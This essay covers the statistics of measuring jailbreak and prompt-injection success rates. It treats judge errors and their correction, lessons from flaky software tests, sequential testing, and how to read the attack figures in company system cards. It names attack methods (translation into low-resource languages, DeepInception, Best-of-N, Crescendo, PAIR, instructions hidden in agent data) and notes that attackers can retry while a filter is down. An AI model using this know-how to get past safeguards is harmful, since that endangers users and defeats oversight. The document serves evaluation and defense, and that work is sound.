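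More goals are needed to tell whether the minimum success rate is real or only an effect of the limited test set. If every goal an attacker might have succeeds at least 0.3% of the time, the exponential phase should begin at about the same number of attempts with 4,000 goals as with 400. If the minimum is only an effect of the test set, the phase should begin later with 4,000. The Beta and log-normal distributions differ mainly in how many very hard goals they predict. To tell which is more accurate, researchers would need to fit both to the same small number of runs on thousands of goals, then compare their forecasts with long tests on goals left out of the fit. Comparisons so far have used a few hundred goals at most.

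All of these tests would also need a very accurate judge. If a judge wrongly marks 0.3% of refusals as successes, every goal appears to have a success probability of at least 0.3%. About 95% of impossible goals would then seem to succeed within 1,000 attempts, and the curve would turn exponential even if the model had never given harmful help.

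## Correcting for errors by the judge

A judge can err by flagging a harmless response as a success for the attacker or by missing a harmful one. When real successes are rare, even a very small rate of false flags can account for most of the measured success rate.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a share $p$ of all responses is harmful, the judge correctly flags $\text{TPR}\times p$ of the total and wrongly flags $\text{FPR}\times(1-p)$. The measured rate $m$ is the sum:

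$$m = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 attempts and 10 of them succeed, so the true rate is 0.1%. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5% will flag about 9 of the 10 harmful responses and 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.59%, almost six times the true rate, and 85% of the flagged responses are harmless. The table shows the same judge at other true rates.

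| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 85% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 98% |

The judge's two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 4.8%. Above that, the judge misses more successes than it falsely reports, so the measured rate is too low. Below that, the measured rate is too high, and it hardly changes across the lowest true rates in the table. A developer who cut the true rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, would see the measured rate fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

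### False alarms add up over repeated attempts

In ASR@k, false flags accumulate over attempts just as real successes do. If none of $k$ responses is harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is $1-(1-\text{FPR})^k$. With an FPR of 1%, this chance is 9.6% for ten attempts, 39.5% for 50 and 63% for 100.

Real errors are spread less evenly. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses per request, their judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of the requests to the safest model. If every request were equally prone to false flags, the FPR could be no higher than about 0.002%. Judges can evidently be almost perfect on plain refusals.

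Automatic judges do much worse on responses that neither refuse nor clearly help. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels on two sets of responses. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on a set published by its developers and 3.9% on a second set, which contains no outright refusals. The published scores imply that JADES flagged 77 of the 330 responses in the second set and was right about 67 of them, or 87%. But people had labelled 22% of that set as harmful. If only 1% had been harmful, the same error rates would have made 19% of the flags correct.

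A judge's FPR therefore depends on what the harmless responses look like. An FPR measured on ambiguous responses is too high for a test where the model nearly always refuses, and one measured on plain refusals is too low for an attack that produces a lot of confused text.

### Working back to the true rate

Solving the equation for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it turns the measured 0.59% back into 0.1%.

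The difficulty is that nobody knows the judge's exact error rates. The tester has to estimate them from a sample of responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model judges and add up the uncertainty from all three estimates:

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}+p^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

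Here $n$ is the number of attempts in the test, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the labelled sample.

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, people label 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful responses, and the judge gets 5 of the harmless and 10 of the harmful ones wrong. The standard error of the corrected rate is then 0.26 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty in the false positive rate. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.57%. The labelled sample would contain six or more false flags 38% of the time, and the formula would then give a negative rate. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points would take about 24,000 labelled harmless responses, even with unlimited attempts in the test.

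Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide the labelling between harmful and harmless responses. In this example, the best ratio is about 38 harmless responses for each harmful one, because the FPR matters much more.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's success rate without estimating its two error rates. The tester labels a random sample of the test's responses, calculates the judge's rate minus the human rate on that sample, and subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the rest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if successes are more common among the labelled responses than in the test, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid as long as the judge's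 error rates are the same in both. With a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 responses contains one success on average, so a tester who wants to measure how many successes the judge misses has to collect harmful examples on purpose.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a more direct way to support a claim that the true rate is below some limit. The method compares the measured rate with the rate the judge would produce if the model were exactly at the limit. For a limit of 1% and the judge in the example, that rate is 1.4%. The measured rate has to be further below 1.4% when there are fewer labelled responses.

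If the judge flags nothing, the rule of three bounds only the measured rate $m$. After 300 attempts with no flags, $m$ is below about 1%. Since $m$ is at least $\text{TPR}\times p$, the true rate $p$ is below about 1% divided by the TPR, which is 1.1% for a judge that catches 90% of successes and 5% for one that catches 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It points out that a measured rate of 0% gives no bound on the true rate if nobody has checked the judge against human labels.

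### The same judge can favour one model or attack

If a judge made the same errors on every model, it would distort the rates but usually leave the ranking intact. In practice its errors depend on how the model writes, and measured rates may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on each model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This can happen if the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one model, and 76% and 16% on the other. They also cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful help, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

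A response's style can also cause a judge to miss a successful jailbreak. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

Correcting the measured rates for the judge's errors can make a comparison worse if the same error rates are used for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts made it look 12.7 points less accurate. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which was 38 points for Qwen and only 9 for Gemma, and a small divisor magnifies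 any mismatch between the models' error rates. With a judge this poor, two alternatives didn't estimate the gap well either. Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to that number, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) Four other judges were close to chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

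That "coin flip" result comes from a hard set of responses. Each had already convinced one judge, and the set excluded the plain refusals that judges handle well. The result still casts doubt on the reported success rates of attacks that make thousands of attempts and keep whatever the judge flags. In one comparison, Best-of-N, the random-variation attack that Hughes and colleagues introduced, had the highest raw success rate. It had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

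Multiplying by precision is reasonable for a share of attempts, though it ignores successes that the judge missed. For ASR@k, it underestimates success on goals with several flags. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flags on a goal is right. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. Voting among several judges helped little, because on some goals nearly all the judges made the same mistake.

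### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter in an ordinary benchmark. In October 2026 they reported results from three judging methods for eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), with 50 harmful requests each. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model follows StrongREJECT's published scoring instructions to assess whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

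One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the response back. Its success rate over the 150 combinations of request and model was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two procedures and last under the third. A review of 50 responses from Vicuna found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The procedures disagree because such a response contains neither a refusal nor any help.

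DeepInception, the attack that uses layers of fiction, never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the Qwen3 judge, so the Qwen3 judge isn't just stricter. The results don't show which judge is right, because there are no human labels for the individual responses. The same Qwen3 model also wrote the prompts for the attack it scored highest. The two judges' results weren't always based on the same response, because a separate model chose one response for the classifier, while the Qwen3 judge scored all of them and kept the highest score.

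Very small error rates could explain why the measured success rates differed so much in their test of plain requests repeated 100 times. Keyword matching gave 100%, the classifier 80%, the Qwen3 judge 50% and the informal reading about 42%. If 21 of the 50 requests really succeeded, the Qwen3 judge would reach 50% by wrongly flagging just four of the other 29, and a false positive rate of 0.15% per response would be enough to cause that. A rate of 5% would flag practically all 29, as keyword matching did. The 42% is also uncertain, because the informal reading used no written criteria.

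### When the judge's verdict is random

A model judge also draws its words at random unless its temperature is 0, so it can flag a response once and pass the identical text the next time. Monteuuis and colleagues, who want a jailbreak to count only if it works every time, tested the effect of requiring several harmful verdicts. They ran four attacks on five open models, with two sizes of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. Requiring ten unanimous harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. The rate for the PAIR attack, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

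They present these drops as a sign that published jailbreaks are less reliable than they look. But the drops vanished when they set the judge's temperature to 0. Every curve was flat, with the same success rate for ten verdicts as for one, and they attribute the decline "entirely" to randomness in the judge. If the attacks were unreliable, new responses to the same prompt would sometimes be harmless, and a deterministic judge would detect that. A flat curve means either that the judge was scoring the same stored response repeatedly or that each prompt had the same outcome every time. The paper's description of the procedure is consistent with both, and the drops don't measure how reliable the attacks are in either case.

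They give an example in which judge noise alone changes the measured success rate. Out of ten responses, seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline, each flagged half the time. The expected rate is 85% if each response is judged once, but about 70% if a response counts as harmful only when all ten of its verdicts flag it, even though the responses are the same.

Requiring all ten verdicts to agree also undercounts real successes. A judge that flags a truly harmful response 95% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Crescendo, an attack that builds up over a conversation, had a success rate of 32% under this rule at a judge temperature of 1, compared with 86% at temperature 0. Much of that drop could be real successes that the judge failed to flag in one verdict out of ten. Averaging the ten verdicts would lose less information.

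The size of the drops is uncertain too. Monteuuis and colleagues mention an evaluation set of 10 prompts, so one changed verdict would move the rate by 10 percentage points. Yet they calculate their confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. If the set had only 10 prompts, those intervals are at most a tenth as wide as they should be.

### A procedure for small numbers of successes

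The judge should run at temperature 0, with a fixed version and fixed instructions. This removes most of the noise but none of the bias, since a deterministic judge that misclassifies a response will do so every time. Commercial models may still vary a little at temperature 0. When Monteuuis and colleagues repeated 20 ordinary prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical text 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. A tester can judge a few hundred responses twice to see how many verdicts change.

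If few responses are flagged, people should read all of them. In the example with 10,000 attempts, they would read 59 responses and find about nine real successes. The Wilson interval for 9 in 10,000 is 0.05% to 0.17%, and dividing by the TPR of 90% gives 0.05% to 0.19%. Correcting the rate by formula, which required labelling 1,100 responses, gave an interval of 0 to 0.57%. Reading the flagged responses takes about a twentieth of the work and is far more precise, because it removes the false positives instead of estimating their number. For ASR@k, a goal should count as a success only once a person has confirmed one, and the attempts should continue if the person rejects the first flagged response.

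Successes that the judge missed are harder to find. If people read 300 random unflagged responses and none is harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share is 1%, which still allows 99 missed successes, eleven times as many as the test found. To estimate the TPR, testers need responses that are already known to be harmful and are as similar as possible to what the attack produces. It also makes sense to read the responses that the judge scored just below its threshold.

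Human labels also contain errors. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors labeled 1,200 responses without knowing the judge's verdict, the model or each other's labels. Their agreement on what counted as a refusal was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their disagreements before comparing the results with the judge. Written criteria and a second reader matter most for borderline responses, which are also the ones the judge gets wrong.

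When there are too many flags to read, the tester can label a random sample, but needs a separate one for each combination of model and attack. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim if the rates are high or differ a lot between models. The report should also include the uncorrected rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, gives the uncorrected rate as the main result and the corrected one to show how much judge errors could matter. Labelling 100 responses for each of Nguyen and colleagues' 24 combinations would take 2,400 labels, twice as many as Chang and colleagues collected. A tester who can't label that many will learn more by comparing fewer attacks, using a judge whose error rates are known.

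## What research on flaky software tests teaches

Software engineers had to deal with random test results long before anyone tested a language model. A large company keeps thousands or even millions of automated tests, each a short program that runs part of a product and checks the result. The company reruns them after code changes, and a failure should mean that a change broke something. But some tests, called flaky tests, both pass and fail on unchanged code. Researchers have rerun these tests thousands of times to find out why and how often they fail.

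### How common flaky tests are

Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree and that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result. An average project had around 1,000 tests, and all had to pass before a release, so about 15 would probably fail without a real cause. If flaky failures were independent, all 1,000 tests would pass in only about three of every ten million runs of the full set.

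About 84% of the switches from passing to failing at Google involved a flaky test. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) cites Google figures in which flaky tests caused 4.6% of failures, or 73,000 of 1.6 million a day. The two percentages probably differ because a test broken by a code change fails on every run until someone fixes the code. That adds many failures but only one switch from passing to failing, while a flaky test switches repeatedly.

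The share of tests that count as flaky also depends on how long engineers watch them. In 2017, Google reported that about 63,000 of its 4.2 million tests, or 1.5%, had a flaky run during one week. Micco's 16% presumably covers a longer period. ASR@k rises with the number of attempts for the same reason.

### Faults in the product and faults in the test

Luo and colleagues studied 201 repairs to flaky tests from the change histories of 51 Apache Software Foundation projects, and identified the cause in 161. In 74 of those, the test didn't wait properly for something else to finish, such as a server starting up. In 32, parts of a program running at the same time interfered with each other, and in 19 the result depended on the order in which the tests ran.

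Some of these failures came from bugs in the product. In 38 of the 161 cases, the developers changed the product's code as well as the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug. The study covers only tests that someone had repaired, so we can't tell from it how often flaky failures in general point to bugs. When a reader asked how many of its flaky tests were due to a real problem, Google (2016) replied that it didn't keep an accurate count.

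Jailbreak testers also need to separate the system's behaviour from faults in their own equipment. The system includes the model's random draws and the provider's filters, while the equipment includes the tester's script, network connection and judge. If a request times out and the script saves an empty response, a judge that only checks for refusal phrases will count a success, and one that checks for harmful content will count a refusal. The tester should record such errors separately and repeat those attempts. But a block by the provider's filter is a valid result, and the tester shouldn't repeat the attempt until something gets through.

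The cause of a failure is harder to identify in AI agents, which can fail because of a tool or a website as well as the model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares their changing test results to flaky tests and warns that developers may be unable to tell a real defect from random variation or a fault in the environment. To reproduce a failure, developers have to control, replay or at least log the random parts of the run, and current testing tools offer little help.

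### Most short tests miss rare failures

Alshammari, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *FlakeFlagger*, ran the complete test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each, using more than five years of computing time. Of 22,245 tests, 811 both passed and failed. From each test's failure count, Alshammari and colleagues estimated how many of the 811 they would have found with fewer runs:

| Runs of each test | Share of the 811 flaky tests found |
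|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 67% |

These shares are probably too high as estimates for all flaky tests, because the 811 include only tests that failed at least once in 10,000 runs. Earlier researchers had found 70 flaky tests in the same versions of some of these projects. Alshammari and colleagues found only 28 of them, though the earlier researchers' logs confirmed that the other 42 were flaky too. Those 42 may fail very rarely, or they may depend on something in the earlier researchers' computers that the new ones lacked. Similarly, 10,000 refusals under one set of conditions are weak evidence of a prompt's success probability under another.

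*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) distinguishes between checking a failure and checking a test. After a failure, a single re-run is enough to show with 95% confidence that it was flaky, because most flaky tests rarely fail and the next run usually passes. Finding out whether a test is flaky at all takes about 170 re-runs. (Both numbers are for tests whose results don't depend on the order.)

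Jailbreak testers mostly face the second task, which takes more runs, so they should choose the number of runs based on the lowest success probability they want to detect.

### Failures that happen together

Alshammari and colleagues' estimates assume that failures are independent. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) used the same data to check whether different tests failed in the same runs. They excluded one flaky test that had no error messages and grouped the other 810 by how much their lists of failed runs overlapped. They found that 606 of these tests belonged to 45 clusters, averaging 13.5 tests each.

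In one project, two login tests failed in exactly the same 8 of 10,000 runs, each time because the computer refused a network connection. If their failures had been independent, the chance of them failing together even once would have been less than 1%. Network problems contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters of tests that tended to fail together, and outside services or software contributed to 14.

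Clusters can make a study's evidence look stronger than it is. One of the 24 projects, Alluxio, had 116 flaky tests. Ten runs would have revealed almost none of them and 100 runs 91%, so Alluxio accounts for about two thirds of the rise from 26% to 45% in the table. But 113 of its flaky tests form a single cluster, so the rise may largely reflect one underlying problem. Jailbreak results can also cluster if a filter stops working for an hour and dozens of prompts succeed.

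A test's failure rate can also depend on which tests ran before it. In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) ran the test suites of 26 Java modules 4,000 times each, in up to 21 different orders. They found 107 flaky tests, more than half of which failed less than 0.5% of the time. Of the 98 tests run in at least three orders, 70 had failure rates that differed significantly between orders. One test failed 39% of the time when run alone, but between 0% and 20% of the time in the suite, depending on the order. The test had a time limit, and running other tests first could trigger a process that made the program faster.

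Order may not explain every difference. Most orders ran on only one virtual machine each, in a batch of 100 runs, so the effect of an unusually slow machine could be mistaken for an effect of order. But Lam and colleagues inspected some of the tests with significant differences and confirmed that order did matter.

Another of their examples shows that a failure rate can depend on how the experiment is set up. Three tests in one project each failed in about half of all runs. Every run left behind files marking certain network ports as taken, and after about 50 runs no ports remained, so every later run on that machine failed. Lam and colleagues started a fresh machine after every 100 runs, so the failure rate was about 50%. If they had started one after every 1,000 runs, it would have been about 95%.

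Prompt order could also distort a jailbreak test if the provider restricts an account after many suspicious requests. Prompts near the end of the list would then seem less effective than those near the start. To prevent this, testers can shuffle the prompts before each round, spread the rounds over several days, and alternate between models when comparing them. For software tests, Lam and colleagues similarly recommend doing a few runs in each of many orders rather than many runs in a few orders.

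Testers can also compare the rounds. If a prompt succeeds a total of 20 times across ten rounds of 20 runs each, independent runs would usually give between zero and five successes per round. If all 20 successes came in one round, something about that round must have been different. The success rate was 100% in that round and 0% in the others, so the overall rate of 10% doesn't describe any of them.

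### Keeping every result

That comparison is possible only if the tester has stored each run's result in order. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) describes how to calculate a flip rate from such records, which is the share of pairs of consecutive runs whose results differ. Suppose a prompt succeeds 50 times in 100 runs. If the runs were independent, about half of the 99 pairs would differ. If only one pair differs, all the successes came before or after a single point, perhaps because the provider updated the model.

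Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) estimates a flakiness score for every test from its ordinary results, without extra runs. The score is the probability that a test fails even though it could have passed on the same code under the same conditions. Facebook's engineers had looked for large tests that were perfectly reliable and found none, so they measured how flaky each test was instead of classifying it as flaky or reliable.

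The statistical model has two unknowns. One, $p_b$, is the probability of a bad state, in which the test always fails because of broken code or a problem elsewhere, such as a wrong setting. The other, $p_f$, is the probability of failing in a good state, which is the flakiness score. The system retries a failed test but not a passed one, and assumes that the state stays the same between the two runs. With one retry allowed, there are three possible results:

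| Result | Probability | If $p_b$ is 2% and $p_f$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | $(1-p_b)(1-p_f)$ | 88.2% |
| Fail, then pass | $(1-p_b)\,p_f(1-p_f)$ | 8.8% |
| Fail twice | $p_b+(1-p_b)\,p_f^2$ | 3.0% |

In this example, a third of the double failures are flaky. We can't tell which ones, but we can estimate both probabilities from the pattern over many results. Frequent failures followed by passes suggest a high $p_f$, while frequent double failures with few such recoveries suggest a high $p_b$. Facebook uses Bayesian inference to find the range of values that fits each test's history. A reliable test that fails many times during an outage still gets a score near zero.

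A jailbreak tester could use a similar statistical model to separate a prompt's usual success probability from successes that occurred while the filters were down or the provider was running another version. Both kinds of success matter, but they need different fixes. The tester would have to store the time, model version, settings, full response and verdict for each attempt. A score for each prompt also shows which prompts have become more effective since the last test, even when the overall average hasn't changed.

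Facebook also found that some flakiness comes from the testing software itself. To measure it, engineers compare a test with the simplest possible test written with the same tools. These simplest tests failed well under 1% of the time with tools for testing small pieces of code, but up to 10% of the time with some tools for testing a whole product. For jailbreaks, a tester could send harmless questions through the same script and judge. If 3 in 1,000 count as successful attacks, a measured rate of 0.3% on a harmful prompt is little evidence that the model ever fails on that prompt. This is only a rough check, because judges make more mistakes on some kinds of response than on others.

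### Retrying until the test passes

Luo and colleagues report that Google reran a failed test up to ten times and labeled it flaky if any rerun passed. Under a later option that Micco describes, a test marked as flaky counts as failed only after three failures in a row. These rules save engineers from investigating false alarms. Lam and colleagues suggest at most five reruns, because 88% of the flaky tests they studied never failed more than five times in a row.

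Facebook's engineers likewise trust a pass but treat a failure as "merely a hint to run the test again". Facebook says it has no good theoretical explanation for this habit, but it makes sense if most failures are noise and a real bug would make the test fail every time. Neither condition holds for a jailbreak test. Once a person has confirmed that a response is harmful, it counts as a jailbreak even if the model refuses every later attempt. A refusal doesn't show that the model will refuse the next time, so it is only a reason to run the prompt again.

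Suppose a developer includes harmful prompts in its ordinary software tests, and a test fails when the model gives harmful help. The table compares Google's rule, which reports a failure only if a test fails three times in a row, with a rule that reports a failure if the test fails in any of three runs.

| Success probability of the prompt | Reported if all three runs are harmful | Reported if any of three runs is harmful |
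|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

The retry rule would nearly always miss a jailbreak that works one time in ten. Developers who test refusals with ordinary software tools should therefore turn off automatic retries. If they suspect the judge made a mistake, they should recheck the original response instead of generating a new one.

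Even for ordinary software, retries can hide real problems. One engineer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) warned that people who rely only on re-runs never understand why a test fails and "can ignore actual problems". Micco says Google's rule encourages developers to neglect flakiness until a test starts failing three times in a row.

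### The cost of quarantine

When a test becomes too flaky, Google automatically quarantines it so that it no longer blocks releases, and asks the developers to repair it. Micco acknowledges that this could easily hide a real bug. Facebook similarly stops running a test on code changes that might affect it if the test gets much worse or nobody fixes it in time. This gives the test's owners a reason to repair it but leaves part of the product less protected in the meantime.

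Someone building a set of jailbreak prompts may also remove those with inconsistent results, which can greatly lower the measured success rate of repeated attempts. Suppose that 10 of 100 prompts always work, 20 work one time in five and 70 never work. The single-attempt rate is 14%, and an attacker with 20 attempts at each prompt would succeed on about 30% of them. Without the 20 inconsistent prompts, both rates are 12.5%. The single-attempt rate barely changes, but the 20-attempt rate falls by more than half, because the removed prompts were the only ones on which repetition helped.

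A tester with a limited budget may still want to leave out some prompts. It's better to choose these at random, or to run the inconsistent prompts less often and keep them in the final estimate. If the tester does exclude the inconsistent prompts, the report should give their number and success rates.

### Applying these methods to AI agents

Recent studies apply similar methods to AI agents, though they test usefulness rather than resistance to jailbreaks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents repairing real software. An agent's score on one pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. A published improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise.

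Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expenses task and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which *SaaS-Bench* takes as a sign that it fails consistently. Three runs are too few to tell, because an agent with a 30% chance of doing well on each run would do badly three times in a row about a third of the time.

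*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the confidence interval is too wide to decide between pass and fail. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 80% of the time, and it succeeds in 18 of 20 runs. The Wilson interval is about 70% to 97%, which includes 80%, so the test should continue. For a jailbreak test that allows a success rate of at most 1%, even 20 refusals in a row would be inconclusive.

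To save runs, Bhardwaj uses a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed. After each run, the tester updates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another, and stops when the ratio is large or small enough. Say a tester wants to know whether a prompt works 1% of the time or only 0.1%, with about a 5% risk of error either way. Each success multiplies the ratio in favour of 1% by 10, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.991. The test stops when the ratio goes above 19 or below 1/19. Two successes within the first 185 runs are enough to choose 1%, and 326 refusals in a row are enough to choose 0.1%. In Bhardwaj's experiments with five models, sequential testing needed 78% fewer runs than testing with a fixed number of runs.

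The pass mark needs more care when a test measures harmful responses. Bhardwaj counts a change as a regression only if the success rate drops by more than a chosen margin, and uses 10 percentage points as an example. A slight decline may be acceptable in a customer service agent, but for a model that refuses harmful requests, the same margin would allow the rate of harmful responses to rise from zero to 9% without counting as a regression.

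Bhardwaj also compares records of how agents worked, such as which tools they used. In one comparison, this method detected changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail results detected none. A developer could use a similar method as an early warning that an update had changed how a model refuses. It wouldn't show whether harmful responses had become more common, because behaviour can change without becoming more dangerous.

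### Randomness that stays in the product

Engineers can often remove flakiness completely. Luo and colleagues found that every repair they studied for test order or for interference between parts of a program did so. Other repairs only made failures rarer. In 20 cases, developers added or lengthened a fixed pause, which helps until something takes longer than the pause. Safety training that lowers a prompt's success probability from 1% to 0.1% is more like the longer pause. It's an improvement, but someone who tries the prompt 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

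Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020) point out that software built on machine learning has randomness of its own, which may make tests flaky in ways that ordinary software doesn't. Bhardwaj treats randomness in agents as a feature that tests have to accommodate. For programs that use random numbers, Luo and colleagues advise developers to use different seeds for different runs and record each seed so that they can reproduce any run. This works better than forcing a model to give repeatable answers with greedy decoding or a single fixed seed, because customers would still use the version that varies. Testers can set seeds this way with open models, though many commercial services don't allow it.

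The other big difference is that an attacker can choose when to try a jailbreak and can keep trying while conditions favor it. A flaky test fails whenever conditions happen to be bad, so its average failure rate is a fair measure of the trouble it causes.

Suppose a filter is down for one hour in 100, and a prompt works half the time when the filter is down and never otherwise. The prompt's average success probability is 0.5%. A tester who makes 200 attempts in a single hour has a 99% chance of seeing no successes, compared with 37% if the attempts were independent. An attacker who tries once in each of 200 randomly chosen hours has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can tell when the filter is down has a 99.9% chance with ten attempts. Testers who find such a state should report the success rate within it as well as the average.

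## Reading the success rates that AI companies publish

A system card can contain dozens of percentages that look alike but measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists 99.79% of single attempts in one test. In another test, which uses the same general kind of attack, attackers have an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

Both figures are for indirect prompt injection, which CAISI tested by hiding instructions in data an agent would read. Companies publish multi-attempt success rates for this attack more often than for jailbreaks. It differs from a jailbreak in that the agent's user is the victim rather than the attacker, but the same statistics apply because testers still count successes over repeated attempts.

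A model's results on prompt injection are weak evidence of how it handles malicious requests from its own user, and vice versa. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card. But it refused malicious requests from its own user less often than any other model in the comparison.

### What the percentages count

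The table describes the main attack tests in OpenAI's card and in the card that Anthropic published two days earlier for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. (Fable 5.2 followed in November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

| Test | What the rate counts | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: malicious coding requests | Attempts that the model refuses | 10 for each of 61 prompts | Off |
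| Anthropic: injections against coding agents | Successful attempts, and scenarios with at least one | 200 for each of 40 scenarios | Partly on, then more added |
| Anthropic: injections against browser agents | Successful attempts, and scenarios with at least one | 10 for each of 110 scenarios | Partly on, then more added |
| Gray Swan benchmark (both companies) | Chance of a success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts | 1,804 or 1,810 different attacks | Varies by company |
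| OpenAI: fixed jailbreak prompts | Prompts that the model refuses | A fixed set of prompts | Off |
| OpenAI: jailbreak conversations | Cases where the model withstands all $n$ attempts | Several values of $n$ | Off |

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions to attack AI agents and builds its benchmark from the attacks that work on several models. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, helped create the benchmark. Anthropic's card also gives results for other companies' models. The best of these is Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts.

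OpenAI's test with jailbreak conversations uses an attacker that adjusts its strategy based on the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, so the published rate is 1 minus ASR@n. Anthropic instead reports the attacker's success rate, so a higher number is better only in OpenAI's charts.

OpenAI publishes 95% intervals with its results for fixed jailbreak prompts. Anthropic gives margins of error for its election tests, except for perfect scores, but gives none in its tables of agent tests. For example, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% (96) of 112 malicious computer tasks. If Anthropic ran each task once, the 95% Wilson interval is 78% to 91%.

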